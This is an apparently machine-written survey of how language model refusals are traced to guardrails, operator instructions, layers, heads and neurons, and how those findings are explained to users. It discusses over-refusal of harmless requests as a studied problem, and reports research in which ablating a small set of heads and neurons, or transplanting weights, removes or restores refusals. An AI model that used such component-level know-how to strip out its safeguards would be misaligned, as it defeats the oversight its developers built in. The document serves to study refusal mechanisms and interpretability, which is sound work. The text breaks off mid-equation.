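# Attributing a language model's refusals to its layers and components, and explaining them to users

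## Refusals, safety layers and what it means to attribute a decision

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request. Developers train models to refuse requests that could lead to harm, but they also refuse some harmless ones. Attributing a refusal means finding the parts of the system that produced it: a filter outside the model, a group of layers inside it, or smaller parts of those layers. Most of the methods come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A smaller body of work covers how to explain the findings to users whose requests were refused.

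A programmer asks a language model "How do I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running program written in the Python language. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same wording as an example of a harmless request that looks dangerous, because it contains both the word "kill" and a phrase that could be about a snake. If the model replies that it cannot help with harming animals, the programmer would ask what made it refuse. Possible answers include the word "kill" in the input, a content filter in the product around the model, and an attention head in the fourteenth layer of the network itself. Distinguishing these kinds of answer takes some knowledge of how a model turns text into a reply.

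### Inside a transformer

ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

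A layer has two main parts, the attention heads and the feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes attention weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds information from them in proportion to those weights. In the example, a head could carry information about "kill" forward to the position of "process". The feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The units in the middle of this calculation are called neurons. The entries of the matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. The numbers computed for a particular prompt are called activations.

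Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block. The equation leaves out a rescaling step. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can measure how much each component added to it. But they can't tell from the sum alone what caused what, because each later component computes its output from what earlier ones added.

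After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A refusal of the Python request therefore begins with a higher logit for a token like "Sorry" than for one like "To". Lu and colleagues restrict their mathematical analysis to the reply's first token because earlier work found that it largely determines whether the rest of the reply is a refusal.

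A model's computation need not divide along the layers, heads and neurons that engineers built. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers. Researchers therefore also work with directions in activation space, such as the refusal direction, which on average separates refused requests from answered ones, and with features that sparse autoencoders extract from activations.

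### How training produces refusals

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Refusal comes mostly from the post-training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on ordinary instructions with answers and harmful requests with refusals, adjusting the weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and training favours the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human judgement with feedback from a model that works from written principles. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) credits RLHF and Constitutional AI with making models much more robust against harmful requests, and notes that stronger safety training can also lead models to refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal.

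Nobody writes a rule that says "refuse if the text contains 'kill'". Lu and colleagues explain the spillover through the way one training example changes a model's response to other prompts. When training raises the probability of a refusal $y$ for a harmful prompt $x$, the probability of the same refusal for another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity between the two:

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

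The similarity $K$ comes from gradients, which describe how the model's output would change if its weights changed slightly. If the outputs for two prompts depend on the weights in similar ways, a training step on one prompt also changes the output for the other. A request about killing a person and the request about the Python process may be similar in this sense, in which case training the model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second.

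This account describes how the tendency arises in training but does not identify the components involved when the programmer submitted the prompt. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that methods for reducing over-refusal can be effective while explaining little about why a model trained with only correct safety labels rejects harmless queries.

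### Two meanings of "safety layer"

Researchers and product engineers use the phrase "safety layer" for different things. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, it means a small run of consecutive layers in the middle of the network that are crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. These are ordinary transformer layers. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), in describing the method, explains that each layer consists of an attention module and a feed-forward network with their usual connections. Engineers did not add these layers for safety, and the layers also do other work.

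Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training page for developers, uses "layer" to mean a level of a product's design. It describes four: the model, a safety system, the system message with its supporting data, and the user experience. The safety system includes guardrails, which screen prompts and responses. Separate neural classifiers do this screening, according to Microsoft's page on content filter severity levels. In this scheme, every transformer layer, including any that refusal depends on, belongs to the model level.

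A guardrail could block the Python request as violent before the model processed any of it. Attributing the refusal to the model's heads or layers would then be wrong, because they never processed the request. To avoid this confusion, it helps to use "safety layer" only for layers inside the network and "guardrail" for the classifiers and rules around it.

### Three questions about one refusal

Even when the model itself refused, a programmer who asks "why?" might want to know where the network keeps its general capacity to refuse, what produced this particular refusal, or what would have led to an answer instead. Sharkey and colleagues describe the study of particular decisions and the study of general mechanisms as separate threads of research, each with its own methods. Papers on refusal draw on both, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

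The notation of Barez and colleagues makes the difference exact. They write the effect of a component $S$ on a single prompt $x$ as

$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a number that measures the behaviour, and the subscript marks a run in which researchers have overwritten the activation of $S$ with a reference value. For refusals, $M$ could be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "To". A general attribution averages $s(S,x)$ over many prompts. A single-decision attribution concerns its value for one prompt, here the Python request. The two can come apart completely: a head that responds to the names of weapons might matter a great deal across a thousand refused requests and contribute nothing to this one.

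*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) makes the same distinction for circuits, sub-networks of components and the connections between them. A capability circuit accounts for a skill across a dataset, while a query circuit accounts for the answer to one prompt. Accounting for one answer is not necessarily easier, because averaging over a dataset dilutes connections that score highly only occasionally, some of them by chance, and an analysis of one prompt lacks this protection against noise.

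To ask what would have changed a refusal is to ask a counterfactual question, such as whether the model would have answered if the programmer had typed "stop" instead of "kill", or if a certain head had produced a different output. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems less of a problem for one specified change to one prompt, because a network, unlike a patient, can be run twice on the same case under identical conditions. Joshi and colleagues' worked example allows a conclusion about that one pass through the network, but not about other inputs. If the model does answer the prompt with "stop", the programmer knows how to get an answer but still doesn't know which components responded to "kill".

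### Observing, ablating and patching

Joshi and colleagues take their framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranked causal questions on a ladder with observation at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

Researchers can observe a model by recording its activations and looking for a pattern that accompanies refusal. They might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse. If the probe works, that layer contains information that predicts refusal, but the layer may have no part in producing it. With the Python request, an earlier layer might detect violent wording and cause the refusal without relying on the probed layer, even though the probed layer's activations also contain information about the wording.

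Researchers intervene by changing an activation and watching the output. The simplest method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. For the Python request, they could ablate one head and check whether "Sorry" still has the highest logit. But ablation removes everything the component carried. If the head also helped to represent the text as a question in English, the refusal could disappear for reasons that have little to do with refusing.

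Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that compares two similar prompts with different outcomes. For example, a model might refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" but answer "How do I stop a Python process?" Researchers run one prompt and save its activations, then run the other with one activation replaced by its saved value and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this for each component shows which ones respond to the difference between the prompts. This pair would identify components that respond to the verb but miss any that respond to "Python" as an animal, because that word is in both prompts. Finding those would take a different pair, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a Java process".

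The direction of a patch determines whether it tests necessity or sufficiency. If inserting an activation from the "stop" run into the "kill" run ends the refusal, the activation it replaced was necessary. If inserting an activation from the "kill" run into the "stop" run causes a refusal, the inserted activation was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and they use simple logic gates to show why. If the model refuses only when one component signals a violent verb and another signals an animal, then in a comparison with "How do I stop a Java process?", where both signals are absent, each component is necessary but neither alone is sufficient. If instead two heads respond to "kill" and either can trigger the refusal, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, and a researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that both were irrelevant.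 Barez and colleagues also use a stricter test of sufficiency for whole circuits, in which the circuit must reproduce the behaviour while everything outside it carries activations from the contrasting run.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a refusal can be convincing without being right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. "I can't help with harming animals" is a plausible explanation of the Python refusal, since people can easily see how "Python" could be misread as the snake. It is unfaithful if the verb alone triggered the refusal and that misreading played no part.

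Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Since an explanation simplifies and will therefore fail somewhere, they want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, by asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

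Measuring that degree is hard. Researchers with access to a model can read every activation, but reading an activation doesn't tell them whether it mattered. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model.

### Who wants an explanation

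The programmer mostly wants to finish the job, and so needs to know whether to rephrase the request, give more context or use another tool. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) lists informed consent and fairness among the goals of end users and calls for simple explanations. A developer who wants to fix the over-refusal needs to know which components or training examples are responsible, and whether a repair would weaken refusals of dangerous requests. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of interpretability research, likewise finds that people who do not develop language models are less interested in internal components than those who do.

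Auditors need evidence that others can check. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that auditors should be able to trace a specific output to the internal computations that produced it, and that certification bodies need tests they can repeat across versions of a model. They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, and concede that the tools and institutions for this kind of oversight do not yet exist at scale.

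The explanations closest to the model's computation are hard for most of these people to read. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) contrasts mechanistic explanations, which require advanced expertise, with the explanations models give of their own behavior, which many people can follow but which may not reflect the real process. It proposes judging these self-explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. That is a reasonable test of usefulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg give a reason not to treat it as a test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Similarly, the programmer could read that the model objects to harming animals, type "stop" to be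 safe, and get an answer, even if the snake had played no part in the refusal.

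## Finding out which part of a deployed system refused

A chatbot usually includes more than a model. An input guardrail may classify the request and block it. The operator, the company that built the product on the model, may have written a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) that limits the model to certain subjects. The model may decline because of its training. An output guardrail may stop a reply the model has already begun. In all four cases, the product can display the same message, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that."

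The user's best next step depends on which part of the system refused. If an input guardrail reacted to "kill" in the request about the Python process, replacing the word with "stop" would probably work. If the operator has limited a banking assistant to questions about accounts, rewording a request about something else won't help, but using another product would.

### What providers disclose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives developers a way to separate some of these cases. *Handle streaming refusals* lists three. When a classifier blocks content, the response carries the code "refusal" as the reason the text stopped. When a request fails an input or copyright check, the interface returns an error. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as standard text. A developer who counted "refusal" codes would therefore count the classifier's blocks and miss every refusal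 the model wrote. The list doesn't separately cover refusals caused by the operator's instructions. These also arrive as standard text, so a developer can't tell from the response's format whether a refusal came from the operator's instructions or the model's training.

Developers learn more about a guardrail's block. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response can name one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other breaches of the usage policy. It also includes a short explanation, but the example given, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm," only restates the category. Both fields are empty if the block fits no named category. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger most of the categories. The response also shows when the block happened.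 A block before any output suggests that the input triggered it, while a block partway through could have been triggered by the input, the partial reply or both.

Anthropic used to return only the code, according to an earlier version of its documentation, and told developers to supply the message to users themselves. It still advises developers to write their own, so users may see a single message that the developer wrote in advance for every block.

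Refusals are harder to trace with newer Claude models, because a developer can have blocked requests passed automatically to another Claude model. The response then shows which model declined, which one took over and the category of the block. But for about an hour after that, the interface may send new messages in the conversation straight to the second model. Those responses contain no handover marker, since no model declined that turn, so the developer has to work out what happened from the usage data. A user could therefore get an answer from a less capable model because of a block several messages earlier.

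Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that users of Claude's own apps see a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that answered. It also says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause a block. The fields that Anthropic documents for developers don't identify which text caused it, so a user could keep rewording a question when the problem was in an attached file.

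Google's Gemini API separates input from output more clearly, reporting a blocked prompt in one field and a blocked reply in another, along with safety ratings. *Safety settings* describes extra filters, off by default, that developers can set to block content with a high, medium or low probability of being unsafe. The same request could therefore get the same rating in two products but be blocked in only one. For Google's cloud platform, *Safety and content filters* describes a second score, for severity. An unmistakable but mild insult could score high on probability and low on severity. A separate code marks blocks by a filter that developers cannot configure. Google says these blocks usually concern child sexual abuse material.

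When one of these filters blocks a reply, it deletes the text and gives the model no feedback. Unless the developer has added that information, the model has no record of the block, so if the user asks why the chatbot refused, any reason it gives is a guess.

Software between the provider and the user can preserve these distinctions. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has separate stop codes for filtered content, a guardrail policy and a classifier's refusal. But these codes and scores go to the developer's program, and the developer decides whether users see them.

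### Guardrails that highlight words

Even a user who knew that the category was "violence" would not know what in the request had triggered the guardrail. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LEG, a guardrail that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and flags the unsafe words. The largest version is a transformer with only 304 million parameters. One classifier on top of it labels the whole prompt, and a second labels each word.

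Training the second classifier required prompts with the unsafe words marked. To get these, Islam and Surdeanu asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. If the model answered correctly both times, even though one question assumed the wrong verdict, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. This produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in two datasets and 86% of those in another.

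Researchers tested whether LEG's highlights were faithful by masking the words it had most confidently marked as unsafe and running the prompt classifier again. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged prompts that are actually unsafe. For the largest version, trained and tested on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, F1 fell from 87.75 to 66.11 with one word masked, 50.31 with two and 37.80 with three. On another dataset, WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered F1 only from 87.97 to 77.68, and LEG still detected most unsafe prompts without the words it had highlighted as its explanation.

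Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the highlights are faithful. The AEGIS2.0 result does show that the classifier depends on the highlighted words, but they did not run a control that masked the same number of other words. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from losing those particular words and how much from damaging the sentence. Removing the dangerous words can also make a request harmless, and a good classifier should then change its verdict whatever it had relied on before.

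The score also hides the effect of masking on harmless prompts. If masking "kill" led LEG to release a request it had wrongly blocked, F1 would go up. The averages therefore don't show whether the highlights explain mistaken blocks, which users have most reason to question.

Islam and Surdeanu measured how often LEG makes that mistake using XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts with dangerous-looking words, such as "how to kill a Python process?" The largest version of LEG wrongly flagged 22.0% of them when trained on AEGIS2.0, but only 1.6% when trained on WildGuardMix. Whether the programmer's request gets through may therefore depend on which dataset the guardrail's developers chose. XSTest doesn't label individual words, so they did not score LEG's highlights on it.

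The other evidence concerns plausibility. One person marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of three datasets and agreed moderately with GPT-4o-mini (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.44 and 0.55). LEG also matched GPT-4o-mini's labels far better than LIME and SHAP, two standard methods that remove or mask parts of an input to estimate how much each part affected the output. The comparison favours LEG because it learned from labels of that kind. If a classifier relied on a word that GPT-4o-mini hadn't labelled unsafe, an accurate LIME explanation would highlight that word and score lower as a result.

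### Guardrails that write a rationale

Other guardrails write a rationale and then a verdict. The verdict can contradict the rationale, even though the rationale comes first. For example, a guardrail might write that the Python request concerns software and then block it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-enforcement, and uses "under-enforcement" for the opposite error, where a guardrail describes a danger but lets the request through.

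Wang and colleagues trained their guardrail, ConsisGuard, on rationales that a larger model wrote after being given the correct verdict. They kept only rationales that applied the safety policy properly and supported the verdict. In a second stage of training, they identified attention heads associated with writing the rationale and with making the decision, and trained the model to preserve the relationship between the two groups' activations found in consistent examples. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average consistency score for prompts from 8.02 to 9.39. Its mean F1 on five prompt benchmarks was 81.58, against 80.82 for GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier guardrail that also writes rationales. Other models assigned the consistency scores, and Wang and colleagues call for broader human validation.

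A rationale that matches the verdict is better than one that contradicts it, but it may not have led to the verdict. A guardrail that decided immediately and then wrote a matching justification would get a perfect consistency score. The teacher worked similarly, writing reasons for verdicts it had already been given. A standard preference-training method scored 9.65 on consistency, higher than ConsisGuard, but had a slightly lower F1 of 80.69, so consistency and accuracy do not always improve together.

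Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether writing a rationale improves a guardrail's verdicts. Na trained two copies of a 1.24-billion-parameter model on the same examples, one to write a rationale and a verdict and the other to give only the verdict. F1 was 81.35 with the rationale and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, Na's 395-million-parameter classifier, writes no reasoning and scored 82.90. GuardReasoner scored 82.05 at 1 billion parameters and 82.50 at 3 billion, and the 1-billion-parameter version needed about a hundred times as much computation as LeanGuard. Na acknowledges that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

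Whether a rationale influences a guardrail's verdict is a separate question from whether the guardrail needs it to be accurate. Na concludes that a reasoning guardrail has largely decided before it writes its rationale. When Na had the guardrail write new rationales for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of them. A probe trained to read the verdict from the model's activations also gave about the same confidence, 0.67, near the start of the rationale as at the end.

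That may well be right, but neither result proves it. New rationales for the same prompt probably contain much the same argument, so the verdict would stay the same even if the rationale determined it. The probe shows that information about the verdict was present early, but the later text could still have affected the verdict. A more direct test would give the guardrail a rationale for the opposite conclusion and check whether the verdict changed to match. Na also did not test ConsisGuard, whose second training stage is meant to strengthen the link between rationale and verdict.

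Writing a rationale for every request is slow, so some newer guardrails produce one only when someone asks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called LR-Guard. It adds 32 special tokens to the prompt: eight for a harmless reading of the request, eight for a harmful reading and sixteen for comparing them. The model processes all of them in one pass, then gives its verdict and identifies any unsafe phrases. This takes about half a second, compared with almost ten seconds for the teacher model, which writes out its reasoning. On request, a second set of trained weights converts the stored activations into text. Because this text comes after the verdict, it can't have caused the decision and can at best accurately describe the activations that did.

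Islam and colleagues report that the reconstructed text is very similar to the teacher's reasoning, scoring between 0.83 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But the teacher is a separate guardrail with a different accuracy from LR-Guard's, so the two must sometimes reach different verdicts. In those cases, even a perfect copy of the teacher's reasoning would explain a decision that LR-Guard did not make. One annotator read 100 examples and found that all three parts of the teacher's reasoning survived in 72, and that the reconstructed comparison disagreed with LR-Guard's own verdict in 15.

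Islam and colleagues got better evidence about the special tokens from a form of activation patching, in which they replaced the activations at those tokens with activations from another prompt. When the other prompt had the opposite label, the model's confidence in the correct verdict generally fell. The activations therefore influence the decision, but the experiment doesn't show that the text describes them correctly. The weights that generate the text also process the original prompt, and could produce a sensible rationale from that alone.

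Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, tested how much a guardrail's explanations benefit from access to its internal states. Their guardrail reasons without text, and a separate model, called a decoder, writes explanations on request. When the decoder had access to the guardrail's internal states, 86.45% of its explanations were acceptable for the 3-billion-parameter version and 87.73% for the 8-billion one. A decoder that saw only the conversation reached 83.75%, so access added only three or four percentage points. Another language model judged the explanations, and human reviewers agreed with it on 94.8% of a sample of 386. Most of these explanations are about as good as a second reader could write without knowing how the guardrail decided.

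### Tracing one blocked request

Suppose a programmer attaches a log file, asks a company's coding assistant "How do I kill a Python process?" and sees "Sorry, I can't help with that." The company would need a record from every stage of the system to trace the message to its source.

| Stage | What the company would need to record | What the user could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
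| Input guardrail | Every text it checked, its version, the category, score and threshold | Whether it blocked the request, and by what margin | Which words raised the score |
| Operator's instructions | The full system prompt, and replies to the same request without the relevant instruction | Whether the instruction made a difference | How the model applied it |
| Model | The unedited reply, model version and sampling settings | Whether the model wrote the refusal | Which components produced it |
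| Output guardrail | The draft reply, category, score and threshold | Whether the model had begun to answer | Which passage caused the block |

If the record shows a violence score of 0.74 against a threshold of 0.70, and no reply from the model, the input guardrail blocked the request by a small margin. The company could tell the programmer this, and that the model never produced an answer. It could also run the guardrail again without the log file, and then with "stop" in place of "kill", to see which change brings the score below the threshold. It can run these new experiments only if it has kept the exact text and the same version of the guardrail.

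The guardrail's block was enough to stop the request, but the record wouldn't show whether the model would have refused it too. Checking this means sending the request to the model with the guardrail switched off, which the company may be able to do but the programmer can't.

If the record instead shows that the input guardrail passed the request and the model wrote the refusal, the company can compare replies with and without the relevant instruction. It would run each version several times, because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs. If the model keeps refusing without the instruction, the instruction wasn't necessary for the refusal, and the rest of the explanation has to come from the model's own layers and weights.

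## Locating the layers and weights that refusal depends on

Suppose the company's records show that the model itself refused the Python request. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that researchers often use for this work, has 32 layers and about eight billion weights, none of them designed specifically for refusing. Most researchers looking for the responsible parts start by averaging over many prompts to find which layers and weights refusal depends on, and their answers only partly agree.

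### Where harmful and harmless requests diverge

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which a model begins to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. The work appeared in 2025 under a slightly different title, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They ran both kinds of request through a model, saved a vector from every layer, and compared the vectors in pairs by their cosine similarity:

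$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At each layer, it is averaged separately over pairs of harmless requests and over pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. Plotted against depth, the averages form two curves. According to *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, the model begins to distinguish the two kinds of request in certain middle layers, where the curves separate.

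A gap between the curves is only correlational evidence about refusal. Harmful and harmless requests may also differ in length, topic or vocabulary, and any of these could separate the vectors. The gap also tends to persist once it has opened, because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. The curves can therefore suggest where a difference first appears, but they are a poor guide to where it stops affecting refusal.

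The method therefore has an intervention as its second step. Li and colleagues scaled the weights in a candidate range of layers up or down and measured the change in the model's refusals of harmless but dangerous-looking requests. Requests like the Python one make the test sensitive because a small change to the weights may be enough to switch the model between refusing and complying. If scaling a range of layers changes the number of refusals, then refusal depends on something in that range. As with ablation, though, scaling also affects tasks unrelated to safety.

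In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later used cosine similarity to study over-refusal. They found that wrongly refused requests were closer to malicious ones than ordinary harmless requests were. They also trained probes on the activations of 100 malicious and 100 harmless prompts in each of three models, then applied the probes to 100 harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark. The probes tended to classify these as malicious.

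This could mean that the model misclassifies the Python request as a real threat, or that only the probe does. Zhang and colleagues excluded harmless prompts that might provoke a refusal, which probably removed most of the alarming words from the harmless set. A probe trained on the remaining prompts could have learned to detect alarming words rather than harm. It would then misclassify the Python request whether or not the model's own refusal depended on those words.

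### Copying weights from a model that refuses

A more direct test is to move weights from a model that refuses into one that doesn't. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. The models in each pair have the same design, but only one has had the safety training under study. If the model without that training starts to refuse after receiving some of its partner's weights, those weights were sufficient to cause the refusals.

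Zong and colleagues compared models in pairs. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and its safety-trained version, RealSafe-R1-7B. The second is Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained version of it. From each of three collections of harmful requests, they kept 30 that the safety-trained model refused and the original model answered. They then copied either all the attention weights or all the feed-forward weights from the safety-trained model into the original, and counted how many of the 30 requests the original then refused.

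| Model receiving the weights | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Feed-forward | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Feed-forward | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The feed-forward weights restored more refusals than the attention weights in all six comparisons. When Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the first pair with 100 new harmful prompts, the feed-forward weights restored 61 refusals and the attention weights restored 8. Part of this difference may be due to size, because the feed-forward blocks in both designs hold several times as many weights as the attention heads.

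In the larger test, there were also at least 31 refusals that neither transplant restored. Some of these may need both kinds of safety-trained weights together. Others may be noise, since the models chose their words with some randomness and the safety-trained model might not have refused all 100 prompts if tested again.

To find which layers mattered most, Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. They started from the model without the safety training, copied in whichever block restored the most refusals, and then kept adding the next best. They ran this search for each pair of models on each collection of prompts, and the first block added was layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) in all six searches.

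The margins behind that result are small. In four of the six searches, layers 8 to 11 beat the next best block by a single prompt, for example by 7 refusals to 6. In the other two, the block tied with others, once at three refusals and once at zero, and Zong and colleagues broke the ties by counting safe answers that were not refusals. The agreement across searches is still some evidence for the result, and layers 8 to 11 came first again on the 100 new prompts, though only by 13 refusals to 11.

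Even if layers 8 to 11 are the best single block, they account for only a modest part of the first pair's refusals. Copying both kinds of weights from the first half of the network, which includes these layers, restored 24 of the 100 refusals, while copying them from the second half restored 44. In the Llama pair, the first half did better on two of the three collections, and the halves tied on the third.

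The blocks' effects also aren't additive. On TwinPrompt, the first pair's refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches included at least one such fall. Single layers showed a similar pattern. Layer 8 alone restored 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three collections, but layers 8 and 9 together restored only 2, 3 and 2. These numbers are small, so some of the falls could be chance. But interactions are to be expected, since each layer works on the output of earlier layers, and a transplanted block may receive inputs unlike those it had during training.

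A block's contribution depends on which other blocks are present, so no one can assign each block a fixed share of refusal.

The feed-forward weights that restored wanted refusals also restored refusals of harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts when given all its partner's feed-forward weights, and none when given the attention weights instead. In the larger test, it refused 33 of 100 with the feed-forward weights and 2 of 100 with the attention weights. These are not rates for everyday use, because Zong and colleagues had picked harmless prompts on which the two models disagreed. The Llama pair showed no over-refusal on the same benchmark, but only five harmless prompts remained after this filtering.

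Transplants can also miss weights that refusal depends on, because they only detect weights that safety training changed. For example, a model presumably learned during pre-training to recognise that a text is about killing. If safety training did not change the weights used for this, transplanting them would have no effect, even if refusal depended on them entirely, because they are the same in both models.

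### Searching with masks

Zong and colleagues had to decide in advance which groups of weights to test. Another approach is to attach a switch, called a mask, to every part of the network and let an optimiser decide which parts to keep. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, start from this objective:

$$\min_{m}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x; G)\,\|\,p(y \mid x; G_m)\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_{u} |m_u|$$

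Here $G$ is the full model and $G_m$ is the model with each part $u$ multiplied by its mask value $m_u$. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the masked model's output probabilities differ from the full model's, and is zero when they are identical. The second term adds a penalty for every part that stays on, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Minimising the two terms together therefore favours a small set of parts that behaves like the full model.

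The switches have to be fully on or fully off, because a setting such as 40% doesn't settle whether a part is in the set. But a gradient-based optimiser works only with values it can change gradually. SafeSeek therefore keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each part, rounds it to 0 or 1 whenever the model runs, and ignores the rounding when calculating how to adjust the number.

For refusal, Yu and colleagues trained two masks together on 100 examples. One was meant to select a small circuit that refuses harmful requests, and the other was meant to select a large remainder that keeps the model's general abilities but doesn't refuse. A penalty discouraged the two masks from overlapping.

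In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions, the search attributed refusal to 31 of the 1,024 attention heads (3.03%) and 0.79% of the feed-forward neurons. Yu and colleagues checked this by ablating those heads and neurons, and the model stopped refusing most harmful test requests, including ones from a benchmark that the search had not used. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 69.7 to 64.2, so general damage is unlikely to explain the lost refusals. This is good evidence that refusal causally depends on the set as a whole, though it doesn't show that each of the 31 heads matters.

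It also doesn't mean that refusal needs 31 heads, because the number and identity of the components a search identifies depend on which kinds it can choose from. When Yu and colleagues let the search choose only among neurons, a set of 0.32% of them had nearly the same effect. When it could choose only among heads, it selected 8.89% of them and the effect was weaker.

The evidence for sufficiency is weaker. Yu and colleagues also report that a circuit with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons produced no harmful answers when run on its own. They take this to show that the circuit is enough to enforce safe behaviour. But they measured whether the output was harmful, and a network with more than 98% of its parts switched off could pass that test by producing nonsense or by refusing everything. To show that the circuit makes the refusal decision, they would need to show that it still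 answers harmless requests.

### Ranking weights instead of choosing a cut-off

The price $\lambda$ in a mask search affects how small the final set will be, and a different price means a new search. *Matryoshka Attribution*, a 2026 paper by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), avoids this by learning a ranking. Each part $i$ has a score $s_i$. At every training step the method draws a random budget $k$ and sets the masks to

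$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

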